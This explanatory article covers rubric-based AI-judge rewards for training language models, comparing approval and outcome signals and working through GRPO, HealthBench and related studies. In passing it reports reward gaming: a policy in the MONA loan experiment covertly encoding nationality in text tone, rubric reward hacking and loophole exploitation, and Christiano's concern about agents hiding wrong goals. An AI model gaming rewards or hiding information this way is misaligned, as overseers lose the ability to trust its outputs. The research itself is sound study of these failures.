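# AI-judge rewards on final answers: approval, outcome or a third kind of signal

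## Approval, outcomes and the AI judge

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy writes an answer, some procedure gives the answer a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For tasks with no automatic check, such as medical advice or writing, many developers now get the reward from a second language model, called the AI judge, which grades the finished answer against a written list of criteria, called the rubric. Writers on AI training disagree about what kind of signal this grade is, and the disagreement affects how they describe the field's recent history.

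### Where rewards come from

In older reinforcement learning the designer could usually write the reward down. A standard exercise has a program balance a pole on a moving cart, and the program earns one point for every step the pole stays up. Nobody has a formula like that for a helpful answer, although people can often tell which of two answers is better. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, the opening of a course on this kind of training, describes the usual workaround. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A second model, the preference reward model, learns from many such picks to give any answer a score r, in such a way that

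P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a large lead for A means near certainty that people would choose it. The policy then trains to raise r, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, though Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI annotators.

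A verifiable reward comes from a rule and needs no such model. The rule might compare the policy's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run tests on code the policy wrote. Lambert traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe of 2024 and says the model DeepSeek R1 made the method popular the year after. The method works well where an answer key or test suite exists, but most of what people ask a chatbot has neither.

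The AI judge with a rubric is an attempt to cover the rest. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and had a strong language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each one, based on a reference answer (a known good answer). A cheaper model then used those rubrics to give the policy's answers a score between 0 and 1. Unlike a preference reward model, which learns its standard from thousands of comparisons in a form nobody can read, this kind of judge is a general-purpose model whose standard is written in its prompt.

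### One answer, four rewards

Suppose a patient tells a model that she has been exhausted and short of breath for two months and asks what might be wrong. The model replies that iron deficiency is the most likely cause, recommends a blood test, and lists the warning signs that call for urgent care. A developer could reward that reply in at least four ways. A doctor could read it and give it eight out of ten. An AI judge could check it against a rubric with items such as "recommends a blood test" and "treats chest pain as an emergency". A program could compare its diagnosis with the one in the patient's medical record, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Or the developer could wait three months and reward the model if the patient has recovered.

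These signals can differ. Suppose the real cause was an underactive thyroid. The doctor, who knew only the symptoms, may keep the score of eight, since iron deficiency was a sensible first guess. The program returns 0. The patient may still get better, because the blood test found the thyroid problem. The rubric score depends on who wrote the rubric and what they knew at the time. The reply would probably score well on criteria based on the symptoms alone, but criteria based on the completed case record would count against it.

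The doctor's rating is an approval signal, meaning a reward that depends on an evaluator's opinion of what the model did. A preference reward model gives an indirect approval signal, since its score predicts what people would prefer. The match with the record and the patient's recovery are outcome signals, meaning rewards that depend on a fact the evaluator's opinion cannot change.

The line between approval and outcome is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A doctor made the diagnosis in the record, so it too rests on an opinion, but that opinion was formed before the model replied and can't be changed by what anyone thinks of the reply. Checking whether the reply matches the diagnosis may also take some judgement. Gunjal and colleagues tested their models partly on multiple-choice questions, which are among the easiest to check, but still used a language model to read the answer whenever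 their program failed to extract it.

Asking whether a human supplied the score doesn't help distinguish approval from outcome either. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert judges an action without seeing what it leads to. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which arise from the environment. For a health assistant, these might include resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, as well as a user's own report of how bad a headache is. An expert who approves of the headache advice and a patient who says the headache has gone are both giving opinions, but only the patient is reporting an effect of the advice.

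### Approval-directed agents

The idea of building an AI system around approval is older than language models of the current kind. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed what he called an approval-directed agent. It has an overseer, whom Christiano names Hugh. For each action open to it, the agent estimates the rating Hugh would give that action "if he considered it at length", and it takes the action with the highest expected rating:

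chosen action = the action a that maximises E[Hugh's rating of a, after long consideration]

Christiano contrasted this with the goal-directed agent, which looks for the action that will best bring about some state of the world. The two agents will often behave alike, because Hugh should rate an action by how well he expects it to turn out. Approval in this sense therefore depends on expected consequences. The doctor gives the reply eight out of ten because she thinks it will help the patient, before anybody knows whether it has.

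A later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, illustrates the difference between rewarding outcomes and approving actions with a small example. An AI system must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Somebody has to learn where the diamond is to reward the system for finding it. An overseer can approve or disapprove of the choice just by working out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the evidence the system had and the time it had to think. Christiano regards this as a large practical advantage, because judging an action takes roughly the knowledge of the agent that proposes it, while judging a whole future might take more wisdom than anyone has.

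An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits how good its decisions can be. In chess, it would pass over a winning move if Hugh could not see the move's merit even on long reflection. Silver and Sutton describe much the same limit when they write that an agent trained on prejudgement cannot discover strategies that the human rater underappreciates, and they treat it as a reason to move to grounded rewards. Christiano accepts the limit in exchange for milder failures. He expects an agent to be lacklustre if Hugh rates carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the fact. Whether to train on approval or outcomes depends largely on whether one worries more about wasted ability or about a capable system pursuing the wrong goal.

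Approval-direction is a way of making decisions, while an approval signal is an input to training, so training on approval does not guarantee an approval-directed agent. A policy trained on doctors' ratings may end up predicting what doctors would approve of, or it may pick up habits that merely happened to score well. The ratings also fall short of Christiano's definition. *Abstract approval-direction* says that the reflection behind ratings must be limited when people actually have to produce them, and it suggests something like a week of work by humans together with AI systems. A doctor who marks hundreds of replies in an afternoon spends only a minute or two on each.

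### Two contrasts that often run together

Much of the confusion over AI judges arises because the word "outcome" is used in two senses. It can mean that the evaluator looks only at the final result rather than the steps of the work, or that the score depends on a fact about the world rather than somebody's opinion.

In the technical literature on reasoning, "outcome" usually means the final result, as opposed to the steps that led to it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, defined outcome-based approaches as those that supervise the final result and process-based approaches as those that supervise the reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, they found that outcome-based training alone got about as many final answers right as process-based training and needed less labelling. Getting the reasoning right as well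 required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. This cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the same definitions on harder problems and found that feedback on steps worked clearly better. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) still uses the term this way, saying that outcome feedback "assesses only the final result".

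None of these definitions mentions opinions or facts, and in mathematics there was little need to. A maths problem has a known answer, so a scorer can check the final result against a fact. The steps have no answer key, so somebody has to read them and form a view, which Lightman and colleagues paid people to do 800,000 times. It was therefore easy to confuse the distinction between results and steps with the distinction between fact and opinion. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two by defining outcome-based approaches as those in which supervision occurs only when "the end result is verified". A judge's grade on a medical answer concerns the end result, but whether it verifies anything is disputed.

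The merger breaks down outside mathematics, as *The spectrum* (2022) shows. The essay is by Ought, a research organisation that favoured process-based systems. In one of its examples, an AI adviser for business decisions counts as outcome-based if it is trained on actual returns and process-based if it is trained on what looks good to a supervisor beforehand, so the distinction is between fact and opinion. In another, a search engine that learns from users' ratings of the documents it retrieves counts as outcome-based, though a rating is an opinion. *The spectrum* also places WebGPT, an early question-answering system that learned search strategies from people's ratings of its final answers, somewhere between process and outcome. Those ratings, like an AI judge's grades, were opinions about finished answers.

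Keeping the contrasts apart gives four combinations, here with the patient's question:

| | An opinion settles the score | A fact settles the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps of the reasoning** | A doctor marks each step of the model's reasoning as sound or unsound | Each step scores by how often the model, continuing from there, reaches the recorded diagnosis |
| **Final result** | A doctor rates the reply; an AI judge grades it by a rubric | The diagnosis matches the record; the patient recovers |

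Developers do use rewards of the top right-hand kind, because they avoid the cost of human step labels. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a training method that draws on Christiano's idea, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rule out such rewards as a source of approval. They allow approval from people, a trained reward model or an AI approver, as long as the approval does not depend on observing what the action led to.

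In a simulated loan office, a model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When a language model rated only the rewritten text, the policy did not learn to use nationality. When a frozen copy of the model instead decided the loan from that text, and the rating was the score of its decision, the policy learned to encode nationality in the text's tone. Both versions rewarded the same step and differed only in how the score was determined. This is good evidence, though from a deliberately simple setting, that whether a reward rests on opinion or fact itself affects what a policy learns.

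A judge's grade on a final answer is outcome-based in Uesato and colleagues' sense, because it evaluates the result and ignores the reasoning. Without contradiction, it can also be described as the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton object to, made by a model instead of an expert.

### Three labels and the claim that depends on them

That still leaves open what sort of opinion the grade is and how closely it follows the facts. There are three candidate answers.

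The AI judge's grade may be approval passed on by a model. In that case, the rubric contains someone's standard of a good answer, and the judge applies it for them. A procedure from OpenAI fits this description closely. Researchers there tune a rubric until an AI judge using it prefers the same answers, with the same probabilities, as an existing preference reward model.

Alternatively, the grade may be a stand-in for real outcomes. It isn't practical to wait three months to see whether each patient recovers, but a rubric that draws on medical knowledge might predict who would recover, or at least which replies are correct. Gunjal and colleagues lean toward this view when they present their method as an extension of verifiable rewards. They point out that a rubric whose only item is "matches the known answer" is a verifiable reward.

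Alternatively, the grade may be distinct from both approval and outcome. The same paper calls rubrics a "middle ground" between verifiable rewards and preference rankings. *Rubrics Survey*, an overview of research on the method, treats rubrics as a separate concept from reward models, verifiable rewards and even AI judges in general.

Whether outcome-based training has displaced approval-based training depends partly on how AI-judge rewards are classified. The rise of verifiable rewards makes the claim plausible. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called them the "de facto new major stage" in training language models, though one that developers add to the existing mix, in a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025). Lambert says that human preferences "haven't gone away" but are no longer the industry's central focus. Neither remark settles how to classify training that relies on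 AI judges. If a rubric score is a stand-in for results, outcome-based training has spread well beyond mathematics and code, into medicine and writing. If it is approval passed on by a model, approval-based training is still used in much of that work, but with different methods. If it is a third kind of signal, a history that includes only approval and outcomes omits much of what developers now do.

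## How a rubric and an AI judge produce a reward

In each step of training with a rubric, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the AI judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion in the prompt's rubric. A program turns those verdicts into one number per answer, and the training algorithm uses the numbers to update the policy. These calculations affect what the policy learns as much as the verdicts do, and can even reinforce an answer that the judge correctly marked as harmful.

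### The weighted sum

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, positive for a good feature and negative for a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for combining them. For a criterion k with weight w_k, the judge returns g_k = 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and g_k = 0 if it doesn't. The reward R is then

R = [ Σ w_k g_k (over positive criteria) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over negative criteria) ] / Σ |w_k| (over all criteria)

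The program adds the weights of the good features an answer has and the absolute weights of the faults it avoids, then divides the sum by the maximum possible total. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Take the patient who has been exhausted and short of breath for two months, and suppose her rubric has four criteria. The policy writes three answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
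|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests iron deficiency and recommends a blood test | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Lists the warning signs that call for urgent care | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Asks about diet and blood loss | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Tells her to take high-dose iron before any test | −4 | no | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | 12/14 = 0.857 | 10/14 = 0.714 | 4/14 = 0.286 |

Answer A gets 5 and 3 points for its good features and 4 for avoiding the harmful advice. Answer B has all three good features but gets nothing on the last line, because it recommends iron tablets that could hurt a patient whose iron is already high. Answer C offers only sympathy but gets 4 points for avoiding the harmful advice.

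A doctor might well put B last, since sympathy is safer than bad advice. These weights can't produce that ranking, because the good features add 10 points and the fault subtracts only 4. Some rubrics have no penalties, and every weight was positive in the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Without the fourth criterion, B would score 10 out of 10 and A would score 8.

### How the scores change the policy

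Mahmoud and colleagues feed these rewards into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on maths problems. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO gets its estimate more cheaply. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of that group becomes the standard for each answer in it:

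advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm also limits the size of each update and keeps the usual penalty for drift.

In the example, the average reward is 0.619 and the standard deviation is 0.243, which gives advantages of about 0.98 for A, 0.39 for B and −1.37 for C. Because B's advantage is positive, training makes the policy somewhat more likely to tell patients to take high-dose iron without a test, even though the judge detected this advice and the rubric penalised it.

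This happens partly because GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, so the sentence about iron tablets gets the same 0.39 as the sentence about the blood test. The judge's verdicts showed which part of B was at fault, but the weighted sum loses that information by reducing them to a single number. *DeepSeekMath* calls this arrangement outcome supervision, using "outcome" to mean the end result as opposed to the steps.

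The other cause is that training reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average, however bad it is in absolute terms. If the policy had written a second answer as good as A in place of C, B's reward would still be 0.714, but its advantage would drop from 0.39 to −1.41, and training would discourage it. So the risk of reinforcing a harmful answer is greatest on prompts where the policy's other attempts are poor, and it should shrink as they improve. A developer could also raise the penalty for harmful advice. With the original three answers, B's advantage turns negative once that penalty exceeds 6 points, which is more than any single good feature earns.

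Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn small differences in reward into large differences in advantage. Three almost equally good answers, with rewards of 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, would get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, about as large as those in the example. With an AI judge, gaps that small may be noise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts whose answers vary little. Some researchers therefore drop the division, but this gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few answers succeed, and the model may learn the most from those prompts. The size of an advantage also depends on which convention a developer uses for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Under the other common convention, A, B and C would get 0.80, 0.32 and −1.12, with the same signs.

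GRPO works the same way whether its rewards come from an AI judge, a doctor or a test suite. Developers who move from maths to medical advice can keep the algorithm and replace only the source of the reward. So although GRPO first became known for training on problems with right answers, using it doesn't show that a rubric score is an outcome signal.

### HealthBench

Developers used rubrics to test models before using them to train models. Much of the research on training models for medicine measures its results on one such test, HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The tested model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a judge model checks that reply against criteria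 that physicians wrote for that conversation. The full set has 48,562 different criteria, which cover clinical accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities.

According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, language models wrote most of the conversations from lists of situations that physicians had drawn up. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail, and from questions that people often type into a search engine. HealthBench has two widely used subsets. One contains 3,671 conversations and uses 34 criteria, validated by several physicians, for critical behaviour such as sending a patient to emergency care. The other contains 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected for difficulty.

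HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Its scoring rule, which *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out, differs from the formula above. It adds up the points of every criterion that holds, including the negative points for faults, and divides by the total of the positive points alone. Under this rule A would score 0.8, B 0.6 and C 0, so an empty answer gets no credit for being harmless. As a training reward, the rule would still produce the same advantages, because for any one prompt the two formulas differ only by a constant offset and a constant scale factor, and GRPO removes both when it subtracts the average and divides by the spread.

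*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit for rubric grading that uses nearly the same rule but replaces any negative result with 0. Under HealthBench's rule, a fourth answer that says nothing useful and also recommends the high-dose iron would score −0.4, below C. With the floor at 0, it would tie with C, and training would do nothing to separate a useless answer from one that is both useless and dangerous.

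A HealthBench score measures how well a model's replies meet physicians' criteria, as judged by another model, and does not measure patients' health. A model trained on rubric rewards and then tested on HealthBench is therefore trained and tested on the same kind of signal.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues reported an early test of this kind of training at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, and later researchers have reused their data. Their medical set has 20,000 prompts, about half of them on diagnosis, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. They also built a science set of similar size. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, judged them.

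One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood during the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units but recommends only about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. The two labelled "Essential" are using the right formula and recommending about 150 units. Three others are "Important", one is "Optional", and one is a "Pitfall" about the risk of overcorrection. In training, Gunjal and colleagues gave Essential criteria a weight of 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. They worded pitfalls so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake, as in the formula above.

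With those weights, an answer that did everything else right but recommended the wrong dose would score 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. The instructions for writing the rubrics describe an essential criterion as one that an answer must meet to be valid. A weighted sum cannot enforce that, because an answer that fails an essential criterion can still earn points for the others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, mentions one approach that arranges its checks in gated levels, but many researchers use the plain sum, which is simpler.

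Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of reaching a single score. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a program computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric at once and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. For an average medical prompt with 16 answers, explicit aggregation needs 120 verdicts and implicit aggregation needs 16 ratings.

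Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. The researchers found fixed weights easier to interpret, but hard to tune and sometimes brittle. Under explicit aggregation, whoever sets the weights decides in advance how much help makes up for how much harm, whereas implicit aggregation leaves that decision to the judge for each answer. The judge's score is therefore closer to a doctor's mark out of ten than to a completed checklist. It could give answer B two out of ten if it treated the iron advice as dangerous enough.

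The reported gains are up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both are relative to a policy trained on direct Likert scoring, in which the same judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The gains are proportional, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%.

That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The direct Likert judge saw only the prompt and the answer, while the rubrics drew on a reference answer. The rubric method had a small but consistent lead over a judge that rated answers against the reference answer without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the HealthBench results. The 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have a fixed answer key.

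Further tests, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training, compared different versions of the rubric. With complete rubrics, the policy scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged, and removing the importance labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In the main experiments, four general criteria applied to every prompt, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The benefit seems to come mostly from telling the judge what a good answer to the particular question contains, and much less from fine adjustments to the weights. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls had no effect because it is hard for a model to foresee which mistakes a policy will make. If so, automatically written rubrics are weakest on the harms that negative criteria are meant to penalise.

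### Ratings, comparisons and changing rubrics

A yes-or-no verdict is coarse, which matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Partial ties also leave fewer differences to learn from. In a group of eight where six answers score 0.8, those six account for 15 tied pairs out of 28.

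One remedy is to have the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies with both kinds of verdict from each of two judges, then tested them on four sets of medical and science questions. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge. The winning margins with that judge were modest, from about half a point to three points out of 100.

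The ratings were not more accurate than yes-or-no verdicts. With the stronger judge, they matched the majority view of three larger models less often in all four settings the researchers checked. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better training to the ratings' finer distinctions and steadier scores. A developer who picks a judge only for accurate verdicts may therefore not get the best policy. But the researchers measured accuracy against other models' opinions, so the finding is more about agreement among judges than about truth.

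Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the judge should explain itself before or after its verdict. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, gives the usual advice to ask for the explanation first because it improves accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, putting the verdict first gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, most clearly with the weaker judge. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then reach a verdict to match it.

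In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, instead of scoring each separately. An answer's reward depends on how it compares with the others in its group. This reward doesn't measure whether the whole group is good or bad, but GRPO discards that information anyway. The drawback is that comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgements, whereas scoring them separately takes eight. The judge may also favour whichever answer comes first in its prompt.

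*MatrixReward* (2026) compares each pair of answers on each rubric criterion, which took 112 judge calls per group, and the resulting policy averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks. Asking for all the criteria in one call per pair cut the calls to 28 and the average to 62.2. Two methods that used only one call per answer averaged 57.4 and 56.1. The gap is large for this field, but the full pairwise method used nearly 30 times as much judge text as either of those two. The methods also differed in other ways, so pairwise comparison may not account for the entire gap.

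A third variation changes the rubric during training. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every reward, and that amount disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. As the policy improves, more of the criteria in a fixed rubric stop affecting training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes several remedies. OnlineRubrics compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy at each training step and writes new criteria from the differences. InfiMed-ORBIT, a medical system, makes its rubrics harder as training goes on, and SibylSense replaces criteria that no longer separate good answers from bad. New criteria can also close loopholes that the policy has learned to exploit.

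A changing rubric makes the reward harder to interpret. A score of 0.8 late in training may reflect a tougher standard than 0.8 at the start, so the reward curve can stay flat even while the policy improves. The standard also depends partly on what the policy writes. An outcome signal such as a patient's recovery differs in this respect, because what counts as recovery stays the same however the policy answers.

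### What judging costs

The cost of judging depends on how many answers the policy writes, how many criteria each rubric has, and how much text the judge reads for each verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch report spending about $12 on judging in a small run of 50 steps, which trained a four-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, judged each criterion in a separate call. The run produced 12,800 answers and, with an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt, roughly 95,000 verdicts, so judging cost about a tenth of a cent per answer. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need more than 200 hours.

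The run raised the average rubric score on validation prompts from 0.756 to 0.795 at its best point. When the researchers generated new answers and graded them with a different judge, the gain was 0.023, too small to rule out chance.

Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each criterion so that the judge's view of one quality doesn't affect its view of another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the judge return all its verdicts in a single call. This costs less, but the saving is smaller than the number of calls would suggest, because AI providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judging each criterion separately with one judge model cost 1.82 times as much as judging whole rubrics ($1.84 against $1.01). Without the discount, the ratio would have been 2.36. The saving grows when answers are long. *RubricEM*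 (2026) trains research agents whose work runs to many pages, and estimates that scoring everything in one call per attempt cuts judging costs by 60 to 70% compared with an earlier system that scored each rubric separately.

A specialised judge can use even less compute. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced a judge that writes out its verdicts with a small classifier, which only estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The judge that wrote out its verdicts took 10.7 times as long as the classifier over training and produced a lower-scoring policy.

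Writing the rubrics is a separate expense, but developers pay it only once if the rubrics are fixed. For *RULER* (2026), which trains models to draw vector graphics, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote rubrics for 30,737 prompts for $2,013, or less than seven cents per prompt. Rubrics written by physicians cost far more, which is a main reason researchers have models write rubrics.

At these prices even a university group can afford judging, but the cost rises with the size of the run and the quality of the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges before training and chose two, the more accurate of which was substantially more expensive to run. They say this is partly why many developers still train with weak, cheap judges.

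## Whose approval a rubric score expresses

If a rubric score is approval passed on by a model, the AI judge is applying someone else's standard, and the approval belongs to whoever set it. Whether this is right depends on who set the standard and on whether the judge scores answers as they would have.

### Where the standard comes from

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so its standard is that of those physicians and the places where they work. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, prepared two Japanese versions of the criteria for 79 HealthBench conversations, one a plain machine translation and the other adapted by physicians to Japanese practice. In one conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a model told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The reply scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which specified Brazilian emergency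 numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted ones. Of 54 replies from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, while 48 met the adapted one.

The Japanese team (Hisada and colleagues) also found contradictions in the original rubrics. One rubric both awarded 7 points and subtracted 10 for stopping a medication. The team attributes this to several physicians writing criteria that nobody then reconciled. A total that includes both items does not express any one physician's opinion.

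Experts can also supply a standard by grading examples. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model at the investment firm Vanguard to rewrite users' questions as better search queries. A search query isn't a final answer, but the same procedure could produce a rubric for one. Experts graded about 100 rewrites as 0, 1 or 2, according to whether the documents each one retrieved answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: preserving the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). An AI judge then gave each new rewrite a mark s of 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and a program combined the marks using the weights w:

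expert-derived score = Σ w × s / 2

The full reward combined this score with an automatic measure of retrieval. Training used 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, so more than 600,000 scores were based on about 100 expert gradings. Rewrites from the best model trained this way retrieved a document containing the answer in the top three results 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% when the reward was only the automatic measure.

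The judge, however, saw only the question and the rewrite, not the documents, so it graded rewrites by how they looked, whereas the experts had graded them by their results. Bansal and colleagues describe checking the judge against held-out expert grades before training, but give no figure in the main text for how often the two agreed.

Most training rubrics come from language models instead. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics from a reference answer, so the rubrics partly reflect the standard of whoever wrote that answer. Other methods use no reference answer. In a baseline that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes, the judge model sets its own standard. It reads only the prompt, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers might fail, and writes four to seven checkable questions.

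Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how far such a standard falls short of a human one. They gave AI judges 1,147 pairs of answers for which they knew the human preference. Two people had independently written criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer had merged the two lists. The table shows how often three of the judges picked the answer that people preferred:

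| Judge | No rubric | Rubric the judge wrote | Rubric people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The judges would do better on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose hard ones, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The last two columns use the same judge and the same answers, so the gap between them comes from the rubric. Sampling more model-written rubrics or having the model revise them did not close the gap. In the five rubric-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues examined, between 54% and 76% of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. If "approval" means people's approval, scores from rubrics like these express it only loosely.

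### Rubrics learned from preferences

A developer can also train a model to write rubrics that reproduce people's preferences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, do this with a system called Rubric-ARM, which trains two models. A rubric writer reads a prompt x and produces a rubric r. A judge reads the prompt, two answers y₁ and y₂, and the rubric, and outputs a choice o. The data also contain a label o*, which records the answer that the annotator preferred. Both models train to maximise

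E[ 1(o = o*) ]

where 1(o = o*) equals 1 if the judge's choice matches the label and 0 otherwise. The objective is therefore the expected share of pairs on which the judge and the annotator agree. The two models take turns, because training both at once is unstable. The judge trains first, using rubrics from a frozen writer. The writer then trains against a frozen judge and earns a reward of 1 whenever its rubric leads the judge to the preferred answer.

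This objective doesn't require the criteria to be correct. If annotators tended to prefer longer answers, the rubric writer would get a higher reward for criteria that favour length. The rubric is an intermediate step in predicting a preference, so the resulting score is an approval signal in the same sense as a preference reward model's score. It expresses the approval of whoever supplied the labels, which could be people or a model.

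Xu and colleagues train a policy this way by comparing each of its sampled answers with one baseline answer from the same policy. They show the judge each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first answer, and set the reward at 0, 0.5 or 1 if the sampled answer wins zero, one or two times.

### Constitutional AI

This kind of training used written standards before it used per-prompt rubrics. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, used a short list of general principles. In its reinforcement learning stage, one model wrote pairs of answers, another chose the answer in each pair that better fitted one of the principles, and a preference reward model learned from those choices. The AI choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

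The researchers who chose the principles set the standard, but the principles were so general that they left most decisions to the judge. The more general a written standard is, the more the score depends on the judge's own opinions. A judge that must pick the less harmful of two medical replies has to decide for itself what counts as harm, while one that checks whether a reply recommends a blood test has much less to decide.

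### How well judges agree with people

If the judge only passes on physicians' approval, its verdicts should match theirs. OpenAI tested this by using macro F1 to compare its HealthBench judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians who graded the same replies. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". Each score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge gives that verdict and the physician does not, or the reverse. The averaging matters because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of them, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

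GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 of the graded replies. Both scores are well short of 1, but physicians don't agree with each other much better. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested an open model, Gemma-4-31B, on the same data and obtained 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians measured against their colleagues.

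On this evidence, the judge is about as good a substitute for a physician as another physician would be. But physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, so in those cases there was no single medical opinion for the judge to reproduce. Borgohain and Mariathas found that most of the variation in verdicts was specific to the case, and little of it came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Clearer and more complete conversations might therefore reduce the disagreement somewhat, though these categories explained only about 3% of it.

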